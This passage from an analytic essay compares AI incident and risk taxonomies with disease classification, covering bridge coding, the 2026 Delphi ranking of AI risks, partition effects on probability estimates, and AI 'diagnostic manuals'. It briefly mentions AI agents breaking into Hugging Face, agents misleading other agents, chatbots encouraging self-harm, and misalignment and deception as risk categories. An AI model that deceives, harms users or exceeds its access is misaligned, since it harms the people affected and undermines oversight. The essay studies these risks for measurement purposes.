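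The 49 percent figure is disputable, though, because it assumes that other diseases should be recorded as the cause of death ahead of COVID-19, just as they are ahead of pneumonia. A man with diabetes who died after catching the virus might have lived another 15 years without it, and an official deciding whether to close schools would want to count his death. The Dutch figures do show that the spare code and the special rule had separate effects. The code provided a category for deaths from a new disease, and the rule also moved into it deaths that would otherwise have been counted under old diseases.

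Editors of an AI database could set aside a few empty codes and assign one as soon as several similar incidents appear. Until the next revision, they could record the new code alongside each incident's existing category, so that the incident still counts toward that category's total.

### Small changes and the move to ICD-11

Since ICD-10, WHO has updated the classification continuously instead of saving every change for the next revision. This brings in new knowledge sooner, but it gives statisticians many small breaks in their trends instead of one large one. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* notes that data collection, processing and coding can change every year, and that even these mostly minor changes can bias a trend. Moriyama and colleagues expect comparability studies to become a regular task, with software doing most of the coding.

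The move to ICD-11 is a much larger change, and the early evidence on its effects is hard to interpret. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026), in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10*, classified 21,938 deaths in Lebanese hospitals in 2022 under both ICD-10 and ICD-11.

| Cause of death | ICD-10 | ICD-11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7,278 | 3,224 | 0.44 |
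| Cancer | 2,891 | 1,751 | 0.61 |
| COVID-19 | 1,099 | 1,885 | 1.72 |
| Ill-defined diseases | 2,781 | 7,347 | 2.64 |

A bridge study measures the effect of a new classification only if everything else stays the same. Harb and colleagues counted less than half as many cardiovascular deaths under ICD-11 as under ICD-10, but they used a different program to choose the underlying cause under each version. The program that added up the totals also rejected many of ICD-11's combined codes as invalid. When they gave it the full codes rather than the stem codes alone, deaths from diabetes fell from 379 to 90. They found the results perplexing, because the rules for choosing the underlying cause are supposed to be the same in both versions, and they attributed some of the differences to the software. The study's ratios of ICD-11 to ICD-10 deaths are therefore unsuitable for adjusting a trend.

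An option that takes less work is a mapping, a table that translates old codes into new ones. *Applying an ICD-10 to ICD-11 mapping tool to identify causes of death* reports that WHO's tables could translate 96.6 percent of the ICD-10 codes for adult deaths in data from Alberta, Canada. Ahmed and Hamad (2026) reviewed several ways of mapping between ICD versions and found that all of them relied on experts to check the results.

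A mapping can't replace a bridge study because it translates codes without recoding the death certificates. In 1999, a mapping would have converted the old code for pneumonia to the new one, giving a ratio of about 1. It would not have shown the 30 percent drop, which came from a change in how coders chose among the conditions on the certificate.

### When doctors change what they write

Bridge coding takes the words on the certificate as given, so it cannot detect changes in how doctors describe deaths. If doctors start using different words for the same kind of death, the change will affect both versions of the classification, so the ratio between them will not reveal it.

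Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the diagnosis for a baby's sudden death that investigation cannot explain. Anderson and colleagues found that ICD-10 increased the number of deaths classified as SIDS by nearly 4 percent, because coders could now choose SIDS even when the certificate listed another condition. A researcher who relied on that figure would have expected the recorded rate to rise slightly.

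Meanwhile, the people who certify these deaths were using the diagnosis of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) less. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* (Gilbert, Fell and colleagues, 2012) notes that SIDS rates fell in Canada and the United States between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, and that part of the US decline came from a shift towards other diagnoses, such as accidental suffocation in bed. *Inconsistent classification of unexplained sudden deaths in infants and children hinders surveillance* reports that forensic pathologists in many jurisdictions no longer use the term SIDS at all. Some have long been unsure how much evidence they need before calling a death unexplained.

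Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the neighbouring diagnoses together. *Rates of Sudden Unexpected Infant Death Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* combines deaths attributed to SIDS, unknown causes, and accidental suffocation or strangulation in bed. Suppose a state's SIDS deaths fall from 100 to 60 while deaths in the other two categories rise from 20 to 50. SIDS deaths have fallen by 40 percent, but the combined total has fallen only from 120 to 110, or about 8 percent. The combined total can't show whether suffocation itself has become more common, and the separate counts can't show it reliably.

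Recorded trends can also shift when doctors' terms, their equipment or the death certificate changes. In the late 1960s doctors began to write "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", and recorded deaths from asthma, bronchitis and emphysema dropped sharply. Better scanners probably explain much of a later rise in recorded deaths from brain cancer, since doctors could find tumours they would previously have missed. When the United States added a fourth line to Part I of its death certificate in 1989, recorded deaths from diabetes suddenly increased.

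AI incident reports are at least as vulnerable to changes of this kind. A journalist who would have written "software error" a few years ago may now write "rogue AI", and a regulator who adds a question about agents to a reporting form will receive more reports about agents. Recoding the old reports would not correct for either change. The editors would need to investigate a sample of incidents from each period or combine the categories that reporters tend to confuse.

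### New versions of AI taxonomies

AI taxonomies change much faster than the ICD. The MIT AI Risk Initiative released four versions of its repository in 16 months. The first had about 770 entries, less than half of today's 1,725. The third, released in April 2025, added about 600 entries from nine frameworks, while the fourth added about 200, also from nine. A chart of entries over time would therefore show a surge in April 2025, mainly because the frameworks added then had longer lists.

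The domain taxonomy has also gone from 23 subdomains to 24, with the addition of one for multi-agent risks. Some older entries might belong in the new subdomain, and moving them would reduce the counts for other subdomains. To measure this effect, the team could recode the entries from the first version with all 24 subdomains available. There are only about 770 entries, so people could do this by hand.

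Users have to check which version of a taxonomy a figure comes from. In its guide for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises them to expect its datasets to change and to check the relevant page before giving a count. Its announcement of the fourth version gives the total as over 1,700 near the top, but a standard description further down still has the outdated figure of over 1,600.

Companies also change the categories they use to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model's overall score was its worst score in any category. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three, so its overall score was "medium". In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, saying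 it would handle the issue through its rules on how models should behave and how people may use them.

If persuasion had not been counted, GPT-4o's overall score on the old scale would have been "low", even though the model would have been just as persuasive. Someone comparing scores from before and after OpenAI removed persuasion could conclude that its models had become safer. The company may have had good reasons to treat persuasion separately, since restrictions on political campaigning might reduce the risk more than a test before release. But readers can only follow the trend if the company scores at least one model under both versions and publishes the results.

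A public incident database could do the same with a year's reports. Suppose its financial loss category has 30 incidents in the last year of the old version and 45 in the first year of the new one, an apparent rise of 50 percent. When the editors recode all the earlier year's incidents under the new version, 39 count as financial loss, 1.3 times the original count. They should therefore compare 45 with 39, which gives a rise of about 15 percent.

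Even that rise could be due to chance. In the rough check from the previous section, the difference is 6, and dividing it by the square root of 84 gives about 0.7, far below 2. A regulator might have started an investigation based on the raw figures alone, but would probably wait for another year's data after seeing the adjusted ones.

Adjusting incident counts for a new version of a taxonomy removes only the effect of the revision. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how often people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. For example, if adjusted incidents rose by 15 percent while use doubled, and people reported incidents as readily as before, the rate of harm per use fell by about 42 percent.

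Their case study of chatbots and self-harm shows that trends also depend on what is counted. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 reports covered many conversations. A revision that changed whether such a report counts as one incident or thousands could affect the trend more than any change to the categories.

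### Recoding the whole archive

Statisticians use a comparability ratio to estimate what the old figures would have been under the new version of a classification. They needed this estimate because they could not feasibly recode millions of paper death certificates. An AI incident database is small and electronic, so a language model can read every old report to recode it under the new version. If all the old reports are recoded, no estimate is needed.

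*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool for classifying incidents in the AI Incident Database, built partly to apply new or updated taxonomies to incidents that already have codes under older ones. This could fill a gap, because according to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the taxonomies the database hosts covers all of its incidents in practice. A Claude model summarises each incident's reports and assigns categories from the MIT repository's two taxonomies. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each kind of harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision.

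Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of the incidents' severity ratings differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points. Mylius gives no comparable figure for the categories and advises treating the trends as illustrative until further checks are done. Other projects have tested how well language models sort incidents, but on different tasks.

| Project | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) | Identify who responded to a harm and how, in 1,060 incidents | On 200 incidents that people had also coded, 87% accuracy for actions and 79% for the people or organisations involved |
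| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) | Label the responses to incidents in 6,893 records | On 300 records, the model agreed with each of two annotators more than they agreed with each other |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Decide whether an incident fits a precise question | Kappa of 0.69 and 0.81 between model and people, against 0.56 and 0.68 between people |

These results suggest that a model can code about as consistently as a person, but that is a low standard. In the second project, the two annotators agreed on only 931 (66 percent) of the 1,417 different labels they assigned. A model that agrees fairly well with both of them may be choosing the labels that nobody would dispute.

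A model with high overall accuracy can also badly miscount rare categories. An archive of 1,000 incidents might include 20 in which agents mislead other agents. If a model correctly finds 18 of them but also puts 3 percent of the other 980 incidents in the category, it adds about 29 mistakes. The count is then 47 instead of 20, even though the model classified nearly 97 percent of the archive correctly. The editors would need people to check every incident the model puts in a small category, along with a sample of those it leaves out.

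Before revising a taxonomy, editors could have several models classify the same incidents, then use the pairs of categories the models confuse to find definitions that need rewriting. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk, or mark them "out of scope" if they belonged in none. It recorded which pairs of categories the models confused and treated unanimous answers as the most reliable. Unanimous answers can still be wrong, though, since models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

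Recoding also can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. A news story from 2019 may not mention whether two trading programs involved in a loss were reacting to each other, because nobody was asking that question then. If the model codes the answer as "no" when a report doesn't mention interaction, multi-agent incidents will seem to begin when journalists became interested in them. A separate code for "not reported" would at least show where information is missing.

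The model that codes incidents will also change. If a database codes its 2025 incidents with one model and its 2026 incidents with a newer one, the number of deception incidents could rise just because the newer model is better at recognising deception. When Australia and England replaced human coders with software, they dealt with a similar problem by comparing the results of the two methods. An AI database can go further and recode its entire archive with the new model, provided it keeps the original reports, the old codes, and a record of which model and taxonomy version produced those codes.

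## How the choice of categories changes which risks rank highest

Changing the categories can alter a ranking as easily as it can alter a trend, and the ranking is often the only part of a study that reaches the people who set budgets. The largest attempt to rank AI risks so far is a good example, because its researchers published enough detail for others to test how the ranking depends on the categories.

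### The 2026 Delphi study

Alexander Saeri and colleagues published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 answered in all three rounds.

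The experts rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so each subdomain had between 34 and 163 raters. For each subdomain, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
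| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full scale had eight more columns, covering infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, rights, democracy and privacy. A global loss of privacy, for example, counted as catastrophic.

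The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

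The first five risks in the next table have the highest mean severity. The figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
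| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points. The estimated chances of catastrophe are also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which includes the estimates for all the other risks in the table. A funder could reasonably treat the top few risks as tied.

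The order also depends on the measure. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but eighth or lower by chance of catastrophe, since governance failure, at 14 percent, also ranks above it. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* (2026) nevertheless describes the top five as "the most likely to produce the most severe harms". Axios makes a similar claim in its headline, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

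Mean severity can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an expert is certain that one risk will cause substantial harm, which gives it a mean of 3. She thinks another is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm, which also gives it a mean of 3. The two risks rank equally, although only the second could kill more than a million people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive *AI Priority Risk View* sorts the same answers by catastrophic share, mean severity or the effect of mitigations.

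### One attack under two headings

If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen, the attack would belong under "weapons and cyberattacks", because people would be using AI as a weapon. It would also belong under "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can help with weapons, whether the harm comes from malicious users, misaligned systems or accidents. An expert who becomes more worried about AI-designed pathogens therefore has reason to raise the scores for both categories.

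Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that the two categories with the highest chances of catastrophe overlap in practice, and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Yet they explain elsewhere that they chose the MIT taxonomy partly because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, and because experts "needed to rate risks that were clearly distinct from one another".

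Merging the two would free a place in the top five by mean severity, and the sixth-ranked risk would move into it without having become any more dangerous. The merged category would still be first, or tied for first, because its worst outcome would be at least as severe as the worst outcome of either part. Ranked by chance of catastrophe, power centralisation would come second among the risks in the table. Environmental harm, misalignment and competitive dynamics, which are practically tied at about 17 percent, would all fit into the top five, which currently has room for only two of them.

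The merged category's own chance of catastrophe depends on how far the experts had the same events in mind:

- If every catastrophe they imagined under one heading was also under the other, the combined chance is 21.5 percent.
- If the two sets of events were independent, it is 38 percent (1 − 0.785 × 0.79).
- If the events were separate and could not both happen, it is 42.5 percent.

Nobody can recover the right figure from the published averages. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to combine the 18 risks at 10 percent or more into an overall forecast. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, and splitting the categories further could raise it. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

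"Competitive dynamics" has a different problem, because competition mostly causes harm through other risks on the list. If a company rushes out a model that then helps someone attack a power grid, the damage could count towards competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

Health officials in the United States attribute about 480,000 deaths a year to smoking. That would make smoking the third leading cause of death, behind heart disease and cancer, but the official ranking omits it because most of those deaths are already counted under lung cancer, heart disease and lung disease. Officials publish the smoking figure separately, which helps people deciding on tobacco taxes. A separate list of risk amplifiers, like the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, could likewise help people deciding how to address competition and governance failure.

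### What the severity scale leaves out

The columns of the severity scale are categories too, and a risk that fits none of them will score low. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer, had no column, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights, which several found difficult. They left AI welfare out of their main charts and say its low ratings should not be taken as a judgement that it is unimportant. But they include it among the 24 risks when they state that every risk has more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

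The severity ranking may understate overreliance on AI in the same way. Overreliance came 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most. The repository's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the ten columns measures either. The researchers suggest that the rankings may differ because risks outside an expert's own field come to mind when they are prominent, or because the experts care about things the scale doesn't capture well.

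The levels are also hard to compare across columns. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and so do a million deaths. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their reckoning $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths, which would count as severe on this scale. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore reach the top level much more easily than one that mainly kills people. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the levels may not match. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

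This raises the ranking of slow economic harms. PPC Land quotes a participant who pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million. The total would be $10 million, which counts as "substantial", the same level as a small number of casualties. Across a whole economy, such losses soon add up to the upper levels.

That sum depends on how broad the category is. Suppose AI causes $120 billion in lost wages, which is catastrophic on this scale. If the taxonomy had separate categories for office workers and manual workers, with $60 billion each, neither would be catastrophic. Neither would even have a level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion. The researchers created this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already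 cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

When experts judge the total harm from each category, wide categories tend to score higher because they include more risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers eight kinds of ability, from deception to self-proliferation, while "unequal performance across groups" covers one specific fault. Their scores may differ partly because the first category covers more.

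Saeri and colleagues accept that using broad groups of risks may have hidden important distinctions. They give the example of "weapons and cyberattacks", which includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. A defence ministry negotiating a treaty and a company screening its users would want separate estimates for these risks. The researchers kept the broad groups because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

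The researchers also did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk is. The two scenarios give only a hint of tractability. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and about 5 for environmental harm. A funder who wanted to prevent as much harm as possible might therefore prefer to work on competitive dynamics, even though environmental harm is one of the five risks that remain above 10 percent. But the researchers warn that a large fall may partly reflect a high starting point, and a fall of 10 points might cost far more than one of 5.

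### Missing branches and equal shares

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the layout of a list affects people's estimates. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with fault trees like those safety engineers use. They asked people to imagine cars that wouldn't start and estimate how many of the failures came from each branch of the tree. Some people saw all seven branches, while others saw the tree with three removed.

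| Reason the car won't start | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | Not shown |
| Vandalism | 5% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The three missing branches accounted for 39 percent of failures in the full tree. People who saw the pruned tree should have raised "all other problems" by that amount, to 47 percent, but they put it at 14 percent and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

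The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Splitting can therefore raise a risk's prominence both by making it seem more important and by giving it two places in a ranking.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for the missing branches. The first was availability, meaning that people think less about causes they aren't shown. The second was ambiguity, since someone who thinks of a faulty starter might reasonably file it under "battery". The third was credibility, meaning how far people believed the story that came with the tree. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity added to it.

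If the list used in an AI risk survey lacks a heading for risks from interactions between AI systems, as the MIT taxonomy did until recently, experts will probably assign too little risk to "other". Some may instead count the danger under security vulnerabilities or misalignment, which would make those categories look worse than they are.

Splitting a category can also make estimates more accurate. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. The true figure was 92 percent, so the split version was closer. Listing the parts of a category can help people who have forgotten an important one.

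Fox and Clemen (2005) offer another explanation for these effects in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They propose that people assigning probabilities to several events typically start by treating the events as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. People start near 50 percent each for two options and near 20 percent each for five, so their final answers depend on how many options the researcher listed. Fox and Clemen called this partition dependence and found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

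In an earlier experiment, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the first group's answers leaned towards one half and the second group's towards one seventh. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

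The Delphi experts did not have to share points among the 24 risks, so a pull towards equal shares can't have directly affected that part of the study. But they did have to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, and an expert with no idea might give 20 points to each, which would mean a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. All but the two highest published estimates in the table are below 20 percent, so a pull towards equal shares would have raised them.

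To see how much this could matter, suppose each answer is a weighted average of the expert's real belief and an equal share:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 / number of levels)

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the layout and 1 for someone who relies on it completely. If w were 0.3, the 12.8 percent for false information would correspond to a belief of about 9.7 percent (0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.8). If the researchers had divided the milder levels more finely, making ten levels instead of five, the same experts with the same beliefs would have answered 9.8 percent (0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × 10). False information would then have dropped out of the 18 risks at 10 percent or more.

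The value of 0.3 is invented. Specialists may rely on equal shares much less than that, and nobody has measured the effect in this study. Still, Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a convenient reference level rather than an objective threshold, and they say small changes to the scale's wording could move individual risks across it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Letting people give a range, such as "between 5 and 20 percent", doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper limits also shifted with the number of options. Warnings may not help much either. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they could not correct their biases even when told specifically to avoid them.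 Those biases came from exposure and memorable events rather than from the number of options, so the evidence here is indirect.

Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect, which supports the Delphi team's decision to let experts rate only the risks they knew. But this meant that different people rated different risks, so the ranking compares ratings from 34 specialists in environmental harm with ratings from 120 in dangerous capabilities. If one group is more inclined to worry about its own subject, its risk will rank higher. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, but it is unclear whether this tendency is equally strong in every speciality.

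A more promising approach is to estimate the pull towards equal shares and subtract it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model much like the formula above, which combines a person's support for an event with a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. In the invented example, researchers could give one group of experts the five-level scale and a comparable group the ten-level scale. The answers would be 12.8 and 9.8 percent. They differ by 3 points while the equal shares differ by 10, so w must be 0.3. The researchers could then calculate the experts' underlying belief of 9.7 percent.

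This would need a larger panel or a longer survey, and it assumes that every expert combines their beliefs with equal shares for each category in the same way. A simpler check is to give half the experts a version of the taxonomy with a few categories merged. If the same risks rank highest in both groups, a funder can have more confidence in the ranking.

### Dividing money

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people also tended to spread their choices evenly over whatever groups they saw, so regrouping the same options changed what each one received. This happened when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over time, and chose from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences.

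The MIT taxonomy divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Suppose a foundation has $24 million for research on these risks and no strong views about where it should go. If its staff divide the money equally among the subdomains, AI system safety, which has six, receives $6 million, and misinformation, which has two, receives $2 million. If they divide it equally among the domains, each domain receives about $3.4 million. Using domains instead of subdomains therefore gives misinformation about $1.4 million more and AI system safety about $2.6 million less.

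Few foundations would divide their money exactly evenly among the categories, but if one moved only halfway from an even split to its considered view, the taxonomy would still determine a good part of the budget. Staff who are new to the field are the most likely to adjust only partway, and also the most likely to rely on a published taxonomy.

Votes can split in a similar way. When the Delphi experts chose their top three concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent power centralisation, and 22.1 percent disinformation and influence. Another 21.6 percent included the loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts, partly because of AI-generated misinformation. The last two concerns are closely related. The published percentages don't show how many experts chose both, but a single category combining them would have had between 22.1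 and 43.7 percent and could have ranked first.

### Cancer as one disease or many

Cancer is the second most common cause of death in the United States if all cancers count as one cause. The table uses official US figures for 2019, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Rank | Cancer as one cause | Cancer divided by site | Accidents also divided by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart disease (659,000) | Heart disease (659,000) | Heart disease (659,000) |
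| 2 | Cancer (600,000) | Accidents (173,000) | Chronic lung disease (157,000) |
| 3 | Accidents (173,000) | Chronic lung disease (157,000) | Stroke (150,000) |
| 4 | Chronic lung disease (157,000) | Stroke (150,000) | Lung cancer (140,000) |
| 5 | Stroke (150,000) | Lung cancer (140,000) | Alzheimer's disease (121,000) |

When cancer is divided by site, lung cancer is the only form in the top five. Cancer of the colon and rectum killed about 52,000 people, pancreatic cancer 46,000, and breast cancer 42,000 women. Accidents can be divided just as easily. Accidental poisoning, mostly drug overdoses, killed about 66,000 people, falls 39,000, and traffic accidents 38,000, so none of them reaches the top five on its own.

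WHO divides cancer by site in its list of the world's leading causes of death. For 2019, ischaemic heart disease ranked first, with 8.9 million deaths, and lung cancer ranked sixth, with 1.8 million. If WHO had counted all cancers as one cause and kept its other categories the same, cancer would have ranked first, with about 9.3 million deaths. But ischaemic heart disease is one of the heart and circulatory diseases, which together killed 17.9 million people, almost twice as many as cancer.

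Each of these rankings suits some decisions. A minister planning hospital cancer wards needs the total for all cancers, because patients with different tumours share many staff and machines. Planning prevention requires separate figures for each cancer site, because tobacco control greatly reduces lung cancer but does very little to reduce breast cancer. A ranking misleads when it compares a group whose members share a remedy with one whose members don't, or when it divides one group finely and leaves the others undivided.

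American statisticians limit the problem with fixed rules about which categories to rank. They rank causes from a standard list, leave out residual categories such as "all other diseases", and don't rank both a group and its parts, so no death counts twice in one ranking. The rules stop officials from redrawing the categories after seeing the results, but they can't make the list neutral, since someone still decided to treat all cancers as one category.

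The Delphi study partly meets this standard, because its researchers used an existing taxonomy and did not adjust it to produce a particular result. But they ranked overlapping categories against each other, and they ranked competition between companies alongside harms that it helps to cause. A second ranking with those categories merged or left out would show how far the order depends on them.

### Why mentions don't measure importance

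The Delphi experts put competitive dynamics level with the most severe risks, though it accounted for only 1 percent of the entries that Slattery and colleagues had collected by 2025 under the same taxonomy. Without a survey, people might rank risks by how often they are mentioned, which would put competitive dynamics near the bottom.

The experts may be wrong about competition, but the number of entries is not evidence that they are. A framework includes a risk because it belongs to the framework's subject, because an earlier framework included it, or because it is easy to describe. A risk rarely appears more often because it is more dangerous. A risk that is easy to subdivide also gets more entries than one usually described in a single sentence.

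Newspapers have the same bias. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the causes of death reported in two American newspapers with official statistics. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about murder as about all diseases. An official who allocated money by counting articles would have spent far more on the police than on hospitals.

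Readers' own estimates were distorted too, and Lichtenstein and colleagues traced people's errors about causes of death partly to disproportionate exposure and to how memorable or easy to imagine an event was. AI experts also read the news, which may affect their estimates in the same way. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the researchers repeated the survey now, the scores for dangerous capabilities would probably be higher. That rise would partly be a sensible response to new evidence, but it might also come from having a vivid example in mind.

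Counts of incident reports are closer to real harm than counts of mentions in frameworks, but they depend on what people notice and report. Suppose a database has 60 reports of scams with cloned voices and 15 of wrong drug doses recommended by AI. If people report one scam in 100 and hospitals report one dosing error in 1,000, there were about 6,000 scams and 15,000 dosing errors, so dosing errors rank higher despite having fewer reports. Neither ranking accounts for how much damage a typical scam or wrong dose does.

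The most severe risks may have no incident reports. No AI-designed pathogen has caused an epidemic, so a ranking based on incident reports would place that risk below a camera mistaking a referee's head for a football. To compare the two, someone has to estimate how likely such an epidemic is and how many people it would kill, and those estimates will have the same weaknesses as the Delphi study.

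Mentions do help in checking that a list is complete. If 30 frameworks include a risk that a hospital has left off its own checklist, the hospital should find out why. It should be just as willing to consider a risk that only one framework mentions, since a newly described danger will at first appear in only one.

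## How far the comparison with disease classification holds

Medicine's long experience with classifying diseases is useful for AI only if AI faults resemble diseases closely enough. Some researchers think they do, and since 2025 several have written diagnostic manuals for AI systems.

### Diagnosing a false murder story

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) defines a disease as any AI anomaly that people can classify, a symptom as a reported example of the anomaly, and treatment as anything that reduces or corrects it. An engineer would examine a system's logs and its users' reports, decide which disease the system has and treat it, perhaps by retraining the model. The paper's accompanying manual, DSA-1, lists 45 disorders in nine chapters, including disorders that affect a system's perception, memory, goals or security.

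*Case Studies*, on the Medicine for AI website, describes a man who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The diagnosis for ChatGPT was hallucination disorder, type 1. The project's *Chapter C* suggests a different treatment for each type of the disorder.

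| Type | What goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval gap | The model lacks a fact and fills the gap with plausible text | Connect it to a search engine or database |
| 2. Compression loss | The model distorts facts when it condenses a long text | Add a memory module |
| 3. Style | Asked for a story or a joke, the model puts entertainment before accuracy | Tell it to put accuracy first |

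These distinctions could help an engineer, because a search engine does little for a model that already has the facts and garbles them. But the reasons given for choosing type 1 are that the story was detailed and false and that it included real facts about the man. Both describe the output rather than its cause. To confirm the diagnosis, someone would have to give the model the missing information and see whether it still produced the story. The website also assigns type 1 to a newspaper's reading list of books that don't exist, although it lists the prompt as unknown. If the prompt asked for a lively tone, type 3 might fit better.

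*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the best argument for the comparison. A doctor can't see a patient's liver, so she works from outward signs, test results and the response to treatment. An engineer who wants to know why a model invents facts is in much the same position. This argument doesn't require AI to be alive or to resemble a brain.

Engineers even have an advantage over doctors, because they can run copies of the same system under different conditions. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. Without special instructions, they cooperated about 95 percent of the time. When Jeong told one to be aggressive and the other never to lose, the rate fell to about 20 percent. Nothing else had changed, so the instructions caused the drop, and the remedy is to rewrite them.

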